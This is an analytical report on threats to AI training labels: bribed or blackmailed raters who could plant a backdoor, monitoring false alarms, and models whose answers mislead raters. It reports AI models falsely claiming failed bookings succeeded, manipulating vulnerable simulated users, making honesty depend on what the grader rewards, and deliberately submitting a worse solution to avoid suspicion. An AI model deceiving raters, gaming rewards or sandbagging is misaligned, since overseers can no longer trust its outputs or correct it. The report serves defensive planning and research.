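At Twitter, Ahmad Abouammo managed partnerships with media figures in the Middle East. Prosecutors said an adviser to the Saudi crown prince paid him for private information about users. Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) gives the sums. The information could help identify and locate users, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. The Supreme Court later found that prosecutors had tried one charge, falsifying a document, in the wrong district. It left his other convictions in place, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

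In 2020, Egor Kriuchkov travelled from Russia to Nevada and met a Tesla employee several times to persuade him to install malware. He and his partners planned to steal the company's data and threaten to publish it. The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI, and Kriuchkov pleaded guilty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The charges put the bribe he offered at $1 million, while AP's *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot* (2021) gives $500,000.

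The BBC case is unusual because the target wrote about it himself. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Tidy describes a message from a man who said he recruited insiders for Medusa, a group that breaks into companies and demands ransoms. The man offered 15% of any ransom for access to Tidy's computer, then 25%, then a deposit of half a bitcoin. He wrongly thought that Tidy, who covers cybercrime, had high-level access to the BBC's systems. Tidy played along for three days with an editor's approval. When he stalled, the criminals repeatedly tried to log in as him, which filled his phone with login prompts, and approving one by mistake would have let them in. Tidy called the BBC's security team, which cut off all his access until it had secured his account.

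A CrowdStrike employee sent pictures of his screen to a criminal alliance called Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters. The company found him through an internal investigation and says that nobody breached its systems, according to *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers* (Paganini, 2025). The $25,000 figure comes from the criminals. Unit 42 (2025), a security company's research arm, found them advertising for more insiders on the messaging app Telegram.

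Most of these attackers hoped to get into a whole company's network, which a rater's account doesn't allow. Bribing raters would also cost more than buying accounts: about $18,000 to give ten raters three months' pay each at TaskUs wages, compared with $1,500 for ten accounts at the price AlgorithmWatch's swindler asked. Bribery makes more sense against team leads, who are harder to impersonate or phish and whose edits affect far more labels.

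None of the five cases began with a threat, so there is even less evidence about coercion. Raters who have rented out an account or let a chatbot answer have broken a rule and could lose their job. Anyone who knows this can blackmail them, including the broker who arranged the rental. A breach at a vendor may also expose raters' home addresses and identity documents, which would make a threat more frightening.

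### Why there is no reliable base rate

Ideally, a vendor would know what share of labelling contractors accept a bribe each year. Nobody has published that figure, and the usual sources of insider statistics measure other things.

Databases of insider cases are useful for studying how insiders behave, but they include only incidents that somebody detected and made public, and they don't count the honest colleagues needed to calculate a rate. Annual breach reports tend to give the share of breaches that involved an insider, which can rise simply because companies have got better at keeping outsiders out. Surveys ask security managers how many incidents they noticed, and companies that sell monitoring software pay for many of these surveys. The criminals exaggerate as well. Tidy's contact, who was trying to recruit him, said Tidy would be surprised how many employees sell access.

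Undetected cases can also distort what the databases suggest about how insiders behave. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that few known insiders joined their organisation with hostile intentions, and that most turned later. This is probably true in general, since infiltration takes planning. But a trained infiltrator is more likely to stay hidden than an employee who photographs a screen in a busy office, so the databases may undercount infiltrators.

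A vendor's own clean record has the same flaw. If the vendor finds no bribed raters among 1,000, the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 0.3% for the rate of detectable cases. But if its checks catch only one bribed rater in five, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15 of the 1,000 raters.

### Working out a range for the example programme

The only rate available is a rough one from the TaskUs case. The company admits that two workers stole data, and it laid off 226 people who worked on the Coinbase account in Indore. That gives a rate of 0.9%, but with so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.2%.

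The figure is uncertain for three other reasons. It comes from a site where thieves were found, so it is too high for a typical workplace. It counts only the people TaskUs identified, so it may be too low for that site. Nobody outside the company knows whether the 226 included everyone who had worked there since September. If the scheme had spread widely, as alleged in the lawsuit, 10% is a reasonable pessimistic assumption, or about 23 people in Indore.

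The next table applies these rates to the example programme, assuming that criminals have already decided to target it and that people decide independently.

| Share of staff who take a bribe | Raters expected, out of 1,000 | Chance of at least one of 40 team leads | Chance of at least one of 10 safety reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.9% | 9 | 30% | 9% |
| 3.2% | 32 | 73% | 28% |
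| 10% | 100 | 98.5% | 65% |

About ten colluding raters might be enough to plant a backdoor, so the second row is already close to the danger level if all its raters work for the same attacker.

The chance that anyone targets the programme in a given year is even harder to estimate. Suppose it is between 5% and 50%. Multiplying the lowest figures gives a 0.2% chance of a bribed team lead each year, and multiplying the highest gives 49%. A middle guess of 20%, combined with the 0.9% row, gives 6%.

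A range from one in 500 to one in two is wide, but it can still help with decisions. Having a second person check each change to the gold questions takes a few hours a month and is worth doing even if the risk is near the bottom of the range. Recording every rater's screen is expensive and intrusive, and would make sense only if the risk is near the top. Reporting only the 6% figure would hide how differently the two measures depend on the true risk.

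It is also doubtful that people decide independently. The lawsuit describes a "hub-and-spoke" scheme in which the first employee and an accomplice recruited colleagues. If bribery spreads this way, a programme is more likely to have no bribed staff, but also more likely to have a whole team of them. A planner should therefore consider the case in which a team lead and most of the team's 25 raters work together, sharing 5,000 labels.

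### Limiting what a bribe can buy

Nobody has tested defences against bribery as thoroughly as phishing training was tested in the hospital trial. Martin and Mercer say that many established practices in personnel security, the field that deals with insiders, have little empirical support. The recommendations below therefore rely on a few cases and some arithmetic.

Limiting insiders' access reduces what they can sell. If a support agent can open an account only while that customer has a request open, an agent who handles 40 requests a day can't photograph 200 accounts in a day. Criminals made similar offers to support agents at two other exchanges, Binance and Kraken, and both stopped them, according to CoinDesk's *Binance, Kraken Thwarted Social Engineering Attacks Similar to Coinbase Hack* (2025). DL News, citing Bloomberg's sources, attributes this to strict access rules and real-time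 monitoring. This is encouraging, but the companies had reason to present themselves well, and Kraken has since faced an extortion claim of its own, covered in Finance Magnates' *Kraken's Extortion Claim Points to a Growing Market for Insider Access*.

Random assignment is the equivalent limit for raters. In the example programme, it leaves each rater with only about ten medical comparisons that an attacker could pay to influence. The vendor should also keep raters from learning which colleagues are judging the same material.

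Team leads need wider access, but they don't all need the same access. The vendor could let each one propose edits only for the subjects they manage, and remove that right when they change projects. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically gain more access than their role gave them, so the vendor should review permissions regularly. Doing this monthly for 40 people would take an hour or two.

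Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive job so that no one person can complete it. In the example programme, the person who enters gold answers should not also decide which raters fail. A bribed team lead with both powers could remove careful raters one by one, as described earlier. If two people hold these powers separately, the briber needs both of them. If 3.2% of team leads take bribes, and each does so independently of the others, the chance that a particular pair are both corrupt is about 0.1%.

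That calculation fails if one of them can recruit the other. If a bribed team lead recruits the partner one time in ten, the chance rises to about 0.7%. The second person should therefore work at another site or for another employer, and the platform should pick that person at random for each edit. The same applies to two-person approval of a release.

### Screening before and during employment

A background check can catch someone with a false degree or a fraud conviction, and it is one of the few defences against a person who joins to do harm. It can't do much about an honest employee who is offered a bribe a year later, so if Martin and Mercer are right that most insiders turn after joining, checks at hiring will miss most of them. Checks can also fail when applicants use someone else's identity, as some North Korean workers do, because the record being checked belongs to another person.

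Checks during employment cover the right period, but they are harder to do well. A manager might look for sudden debts, a serious dispute at work, or a request for access that the job doesn't need. But many honest people have debts, and a contractor who expects to lose work for admitting a problem will hide it. The example programme could afford to have a trained person talk to each of its 50 team leads and safety reviewers twice a year. That person should offer help as well as ask questions. An emergency loan, for instance, might remove the reason for taking a bribe.

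Regularly interviewing the 1,000 raters would cost too much, and many would leave before their second interview. The vendor can check raters' identity and qualifications, and should otherwise rely on limiting what each rater can do.

### Monitoring and the false-alarm problem

A monitoring system can classify most people correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose software reviews the behaviour of all 1,000 raters each month, flagging 80% of those who have taken a bribe and wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones. Both rates are invented, and real software would probably do worse.

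| Bribed raters | Bribed raters flagged | Honest raters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 4% |
| 9 | 7.2 | 20 | 27% |
| 32 | 25.6 | 19 | 57% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 82% |

With nine bribed raters, the system flags about 27 people, 20 of whom are innocent. If its mistakes fall on different people each month, about 21% of honest raters, or more than 200 people, will face suspicion at least once in a year.

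A stricter threshold would help. If the vendor adjusted the software to flag only 40% of bribed raters and 0.1% of honest ones, it would flag about four bribed raters and one honest one. It would still miss five of the nine bribed raters, so the vendor would need other defences too.

Another option is a second check on everyone flagged. If that check has the same 80% and 2% rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, about six bribed raters fail both and fewer than one honest rater does. But the two checks may well make the same mistakes. If both compare raters with the majority, they would both flag a nurse who often disagrees with her colleagues because she knows more about medicine. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as an expert's judgement of the disputed answers.

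Small groups produce far fewer false alarms. The same software would wrongly flag about one of the 40 team leads a month, so a manager could look into each case properly.

Companies have a mixed record of detecting insiders in these cases. Security Affairs' *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (2025) quotes a filing in which Coinbase told regulators that its monitoring had independently detected agents opening data without a business need. Coinbase fired them one by one, apparently without seeing that the same people were behind all the bribes. Someone should therefore review incidents from different teams and vendors together. At CrowdStrike, an internal investigation worked. In another case, described by Finance Magnates, an outsider exposed an insider who was trading on confidential information, after noticing a wallet buying tokens just before an exchange listed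 them.

Software on the computer can't detect a phone pointed at the screen, the method used by the alleged thief in Indore. Some vendors use cameras or ban phones at secure offices, but neither measure is easy to impose on raters who work at home, and neither would stop raters from submitting slanted labels.

### Making it easy and safe to report an offer

Employees at Tesla and the BBC stopped the attempts there by reporting them. Two cases can't establish how often people report, and attempts that fail this way are more likely to reach the news than bribes that succeed undetected. Still, the employee at Tesla prevented an attack that no login check would have stopped.

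An attacker who needs many accomplices is especially likely to be reported. Suppose one in five people approached accepts, one in ten reports the offer, and the rest do neither. These rates cover only people who receive an offer, so they can be much higher than the shares of all staff in the earlier table. To recruit ten raters, the attacker would have to approach about 50 people, and the chance that nobody reports is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. To recruit one team lead, the attacker would have to approach about five, and the chance that nobody reports is 59%.

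If fear of trouble cuts the reporting rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50, the first chance rises to 36% and the second to 90%, so making reporting safe could matter a great deal. The estimate is too optimistic if recruits approach their own friends, as the lawsuit alleges they did at TaskUs, because they will pick people who are unlikely to report them.

Raters need someone outside their own team to report offers to, since the team lead may be part of the scheme. A large vendor could send the client a copy of every report so that a local manager can't suppress it. A short paragraph in each project's existing instructions could explain what an offer might look like and where to report it.

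The vendor also has to make sure that reporting doesn't cost the rater money. The BBC cut Tidy off from its systems, which was a sensible precaution for a salaried employee, but a rater paid by the task would lose their income until someone restored the account. The vendor should promise average pay for that period and keep the rater's place on the project.

TaskUs laid off 226 people after it says it found two thieves. The lawsuit also alleges that the company fired the human resources team that was investigating. TaskUs disputes this and the lawsuit's other claims. Whatever the company's reasons for the layoffs, agents elsewhere who suspect a colleague may stay silent for fear that everyone would lose their jobs.

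A reward could help to offset this. Coinbase offered $20 million for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, but only after the theft. A vendor could offer a month's pay for the first report of a genuine approach. The vendor would need to ask for evidence, such as the messages themselves, or some people would invent offers to collect the money.

Blackmail needs a slightly different promise, because a rater who once rented out an account can't report a blackmailer without admitting to the rental. The vendor could promise not to dismiss anyone who reports a threat before the vendor discovers their rule-breaking. A few people would escape punishment for fraud, but blackmailers would lose their leverage over raters.

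### Whether better pay and treatment would help

Many people who study these crimes think poor pay makes bribery easier. Sergio Garcia, who runs a cryptocurrency investigations company, told Weiss and Roberts that low-paid support agents have "an economic reason" to accept bribes. Martin and Mercer write that the people who fine-tune AI models tend to be poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown.

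The Coinbase case supports part of this argument. Low wages make bribes cheaper, since a $200 payment would tempt few people on an American professional salary. But the case has no comparison group, so it can't show that low-paid people are more likely to accept a bribe worth the same share of their pay. The bribers may have chosen support agents for their access rather than their low pay. A manager at Twitter and an employee of CrowdStrike also took money, and both companies pay far more than $700 a month.

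A simple calculation helps to separate the effects of pay and job security. Someone who cared only about money would accept a bribe larger than the expected loss from getting caught:

expected loss = chance of getting caught × extra monthly pay over the next-best job × months the job would have lasted

Suppose a rater earns $200 a month more than they could elsewhere, expects the work to last a year, and has a 20% chance of being caught if they take a bribe. Their expected loss from taking it is $480. If the project will probably end in two months, the expected loss falls to $80. Doubling the extra pay on that short project raises it only to $160, so steady work deters bribery more than a large pay rise does.

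None of these sums comes close to three months' pay at TaskUs, about $1,800. To make the loss that large for the rater with a year's work, the vendor would need a 75% chance of catching them. A vendor can't outbid a determined attacker by raising pay, and most people who refuse bribes must have other reasons, such as conscience, loyalty or fear of prison. Fair treatment might strengthen the first two. A worker whose pay stops without explanation, or who has to argue to be paid for hours they have already worked, has less reason to protect the company.

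A vendor with 1,000 raters could test whether more secure working terms reduce these risks by guaranteeing hours and notice periods for 500 raters chosen at random and leaving the other 500 on their old terms. Bribery would be too rare to measure, since even at a rate of 0.9% each group would contain only four or five bribed raters. The vendor could instead compare how many raters in each group hand over their accounts, use chatbots or report suspicious offers.

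Raising every rater's pay by $200 a month would cost the example programme $2.4 million a year, which would be hard to justify if the only aim were to prevent bribery. The same rise for the 40 team leads would cost $96,000 a year. Longer contracts and prompt payment would cost less than a general pay rise and would also help to keep experienced raters.

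## When the model's own answers mislead the rater

A rater misled by a model's answer believes the wrong label is right and will defend it if asked, whereas a bribed rater knows it is wrong. Identity checks, hardware keys and better pay don't solve this problem, because the misled rater is honest and uses their own account. The problem can arise without an attacker, because training rewards whatever raters approve, including wrong answers that look right.

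In the best-known experiment, from 2024, raters approved 41% of a model's wrong answers on a reading test before training and 65% afterwards. Other researchers have since found bugs in that experiment, so the size of the effect is in doubt. But a failed ChatGPT update in 2025 suggests something similar can happen in a real product.

### How training on approval can reward mistakes

Suppose a model answers a batch of questions and raters approve or reject each answer. The share they approve is

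approval rate = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that they approve.

If half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the overall approval rate is 60%. If the model improves and 60% of its answers are correct, approval rises to 64%. Approval also rises to 64% if the model still gets only half its answers right but its wrong answers become more convincing, so that raters approve 48% of them. A developer who looks only at approval can't tell these cases apart, and training rewards both equally.

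On easy questions, a model can usually win approval by getting more of them right. On hard questions, it may not be able to do that, but it can easily sound confident or produce a plausible quotation. Training can reinforce this even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. The model writes varied answers, raters more often approve the ones whose mistakes are harder to spot, and training makes answers like those more common. A reward model trained on the raters' choices learns to miss the same kinds of mistakes.

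*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. On one of the tests, training also substantially increased the model's use of empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and statements that were technically true but misleading.

### The experiment with timed raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the false positive rate of human judges before and after model training. In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

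The raters were probably more capable than average. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork and kept the 35 who did well enough during practice. For the programming task they kept 10 of 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. Raters had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

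The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments on the same kind of question, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because they had noticed that raters usually checked a program with only a few simple tests.

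| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The share of wrong answers that raters approved rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, though the paper's summary writes these figures as percentages. In relative terms, the share rose by 50% to 62%. Raters' approval of all answers, right and wrong, rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of answers that were correct barely changed.

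Raters used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. Between 71% and 90% of them made more errors on the trained model's answers, which means the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

Their comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass a rater's own tests. One program passed all four tests that a rater wrote, but only 27% of the full set.

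Raters had three minutes for the reading task, but a passage of 5,000 tokens is almost 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They had to skim, and probably relied on the model's argument more than they would have with time to read everything. Paid labellers are often rushed too, as the American data workers said about their own time limits.

The more serious doubt is about the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the code made the setup unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the three setups, repeated the experiment, and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Their result doesn't settle whether the claim holds in the other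 two setups, but the rises of 18 to 24 points are best read as showing what can happen when the reward is badly flawed. Ordinary RLHF may have a much smaller effect.

### What the extra errors do to 1,000 answers

Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. They approve 80% of the 700 correct answers, or 560. The next table shows how many of the wrong answers they approve at the rates Wen and colleagues measured.

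| False positive rate | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 29.6% (programming, before) | 89 | 14% |
| 47.9% (programming, after) | 144 | 20% |
| 41.0% (reading, before) | 123 | 18% |
| 65.1% (reading, after) | 195 | 26% |

Training on the second batch of reading answers would reward 72 more mistakes per 1,000. If the questions were harder and 600 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, raters would approve about 391 wrong answers and only 320 correct ones, so most of the rewarded answers would be wrong.

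The example programme collects comparisons instead of approvals, so the conversion is rougher. Suppose 20,000 of its 200,000 comparisons pair a correct answer with a wrong one that takes effort to expose. In the reading task, raters' overall error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with one reward model and from 42.9% to 58.5% with the other. With rises of that size, raters would choose the wrong answer in 1,480 to 3,120 more comparisons, about as many bad labels as 7 to 16 corrupted raters could supply. The errors would be spread across the whole workforce, so no individual rater would look suspicious.

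Adding a second and third rater may not help. If three raters each have a 41% chance of approving a wrong answer, and decide independently, the majority approves it 37% of the time. If each has a 65% chance, the majority approves it 72% of the time, which is worse than using one rater.

### Training on feedback from users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users played by language models. The researchers started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and placed it in situations such as a therapy-style chat or a request to book a flight.

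Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. For example, when the booking system failed, the model learned to say the booking had gone through. The simulated user couldn't see the error and gave a thumbs-up.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy chats so that only 2% of users did, for example by approving when the model encouraged them to take drugs. The other 98% gave sensible feedback. The model learned to recognise the 2% from hints about their character, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in their chats. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

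Two attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

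Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to single out because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But when a rater chats with the model before judging it, the conversation reveals something about them. If 2% of the example programme's raters were easy to manipulate, those 20 people would supply 4,000 labels. The vendor could reduce this risk by having one rater hold the conversation and another judge it.

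The simulated users are a serious weakness of this experiment. The researchers cited the human study by Wen and colleagues in support of their results, but Carroll, who co-led the work on simulated users, later co-wrote the critique of that study.

### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provides evidence from real users by describing one of the company's own failures. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

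The update combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company said that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the new version. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

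The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so the trial with users was a poor check for this fault. The testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the numbers look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement.

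The episode doesn't show how trained raters would behave, because people who click thumbs-up in a chat have no instructions and no reason to look for faults. OpenAI also doesn't say in its account how much of the flattery came from the clicks rather than the other changes.

### Models that work out what the grader wants

The models in these experiments could have learned to mislead people without any idea that they were being judged. Newer models sometimes reason explicitly about how their work will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does.

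Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another copy of each on documents with those preferences swapped. They then gave every copy a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

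| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. This dependence is hard to spot in normal use because, if the grader rewards honesty, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves just like an honest one.

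The grader in these documents was automatic, so the result doesn't prove that o3 would mislead a human rater. A finished model with safety training might also behave better. But Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos in which the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Raters and reviewers may therefore face some answers that a model has shaped in case someone inspects them.

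### What persuasion studies say about raters

AI systems can now be more persuasive than expert humans in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with an AI or a human persuader. In the experiments on British policy questions, the AI moved people's views by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9.

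The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The people being persuaded were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

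In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could shift belief in both directions, and people rated it as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy. A developer who trained on those ratings would have rewarded the misleading conversations.

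A long field experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this shifted support by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, although a more sensitive scale showed a small effect. By comparison, one openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points.

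The hidden persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and only briefly. Of the people it was supposed to persuade, 40% never saw a mention. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings didn't change their minds any more than the others.

Raters don't have this protection, because reading the model's argument is their job. Persuasion fades, but that doesn't help raters, because their labels are saved as soon as they click. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

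In other ways, raters should be harder to mislead. The persuasive chatbots had instructions to change people's minds, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A rater often reads a single answer from a model with no such instructions. Raters can often check an answer by looking up a fact or running a program, whereas a political question may have no right answer to check against. Raters are also supposed to look for faults. But *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI, because they thought it couldn't change its mind. This made them easier to persuade. Asking raters to write down an objection before they choose might counteract this, but that is a guess.

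Training on approval probably discourages crude persuasion. When Velez and colleagues used a reward model to score replies to the same messages, it scored the chatbot's subtle replies higher than openly persuasive ones. A vendor that watches only for pushy or preachy answers may therefore miss the ones most likely to mislead its raters.

### How well the remedies work

Nobody seems to have tested the main remedies against each other on misleading answers. The table gives a rough judgement of each, based on the nearest available evidence.

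| Remedy | Nearest evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers and thorough tests | Models trained on true correctness | Probably the most effective, where they exist |
| More time | Indirect only | Probably useful for long material |
| Expert raters | Experts looking for planted errors | Useful, but they miss many errors |
| AI-suggested answers | Raters with and without suggestions | May do harm |
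| AI-written critiques | Experts' verdicts on AI reviews | Promising but unproven for raters |
| Judging outcomes later | No direct measurement | Worth trying on a sample |

#### Reference answers and tests

Wen and colleagues also trained their models on true correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all of a problem's tests (34 on average). Both models got better at their tasks, and raters' false positive rate rose far less than it had with the flawed rewards. The critics' doubts about the code may apply to this comparison too, but the result makes sense, because a reward based only on correctness gives a model nothing extra for being convincing.

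Weak tests offer less protection. The programming model that misled raters had trained on only the two easiest tests. A vendor should keep some harder tests out of training and use them to check whether high-scoring programs work.

Many tasks have no ready answer, so someone has to write one. In the example programme, writing a reference answer might take 15 minutes, or 5,000 hours for all 20,000 difficult comparisons. At the American workers' median of $15 an hour, that would cost $75,000. Specialist subjects would cost far more. Whoever writes the references also gains the same power as someone who sets gold answers.

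#### More time

The timed experiment gave no raters a longer limit, so it can't show how much extra time would have helped. The reading test's official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that patient readers can usually work them out.

However, the first reward model in the reading task had also learned from people who judged without a time limit, and the model trained on it still misled raters about as much as the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. This isn't a fair test, because those people made their judgements for a different study, but it suggests that careful labels may not be enough if the reward model learns the wrong pattern from them.

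Adding 12 minutes to all 200,000 comparisons would take 40,000 hours and cost $600,000 at $15 an hour. Adding the time only to the most difficult tenth would cost $60,000. Raters could identify many of the difficult comparisons if the platform let them ask for more time without losing pay. Outlier reportedly halves pay once a task runs over its time limit, which encourages raters to rush.

#### Expert raters

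Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also often recognised a problem without changing their own rating. Although the students in the programming task were experienced in Python, they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

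Neither experiment compared experts with ordinary raters, so the benefit of expertise remains unmeasured. Recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour. At that rate, having lawyers judge 1,000 legal comparisons, at 15 minutes each, would cost $100,000. Experts are therefore better suited to checking a sample than to replacing the raters.

#### Suggestions and critiques from AI

Help from an AI can make raters worse at catching that AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI's plan was unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three answers suggested by one of Anthropic's Claude models, or worked through smaller steps, most of which Google's Gemini had filled in.

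| Help from AI | Overall accuracy, without and with help | Accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% |
| Steps filled in | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

Raters with help did better on the questions the AI got right but corrected far fewer of its mistakes, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Correcting those mistakes is the reason for having human raters. In one set of tasks, raters recognised 90% of the unsafe plans when working alone, compared with 81% with suggestions and 85% with filled-in steps. The researchers warn that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the difference.

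Raters working alone were right and the Claude model was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions. The raters' mistakes also overlapped with the Claude model's less than Gemini's did. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that people find it harder to add value where an AI already does better than they do. A vendor should therefore have raters record their own judgement before they see any suggestion.

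A critique, by contrast, points out possible faults and leaves the verdict to the rater. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviews raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer. However, their accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points below the human's 92.3%, so roughly one AI criticism in six was wrong. A scientist can dismiss a bad criticism, but a rater with three minutes might reject a good answer because of it.

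A vendor could test whether critiques help its raters by using gold questions with deliberately convincing wrong answers. Only half the raters would see the critiques. If each group made 200 judgements of wrong answers, a fall in the false positive rate from 65% to 50% would be unlikely to be due to chance. The vendor should also count how many correct answers each group rejects.

#### Judging outcomes later

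Users eventually discover some mistakes, such as a flight that was never booked, and a thumbs-down at that point is more informative than an earlier thumbs-up. In its first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Later feedback might have helped, but OpenAI reported no measurement of this.

People can also recover from being misled. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of the conversations that promoted a conspiracy. The correction matters more than the delay, since a rater who only sees the same persuasive answer again later may make the same mistake. Waiting also slows training, and many answers never have an observable outcome.

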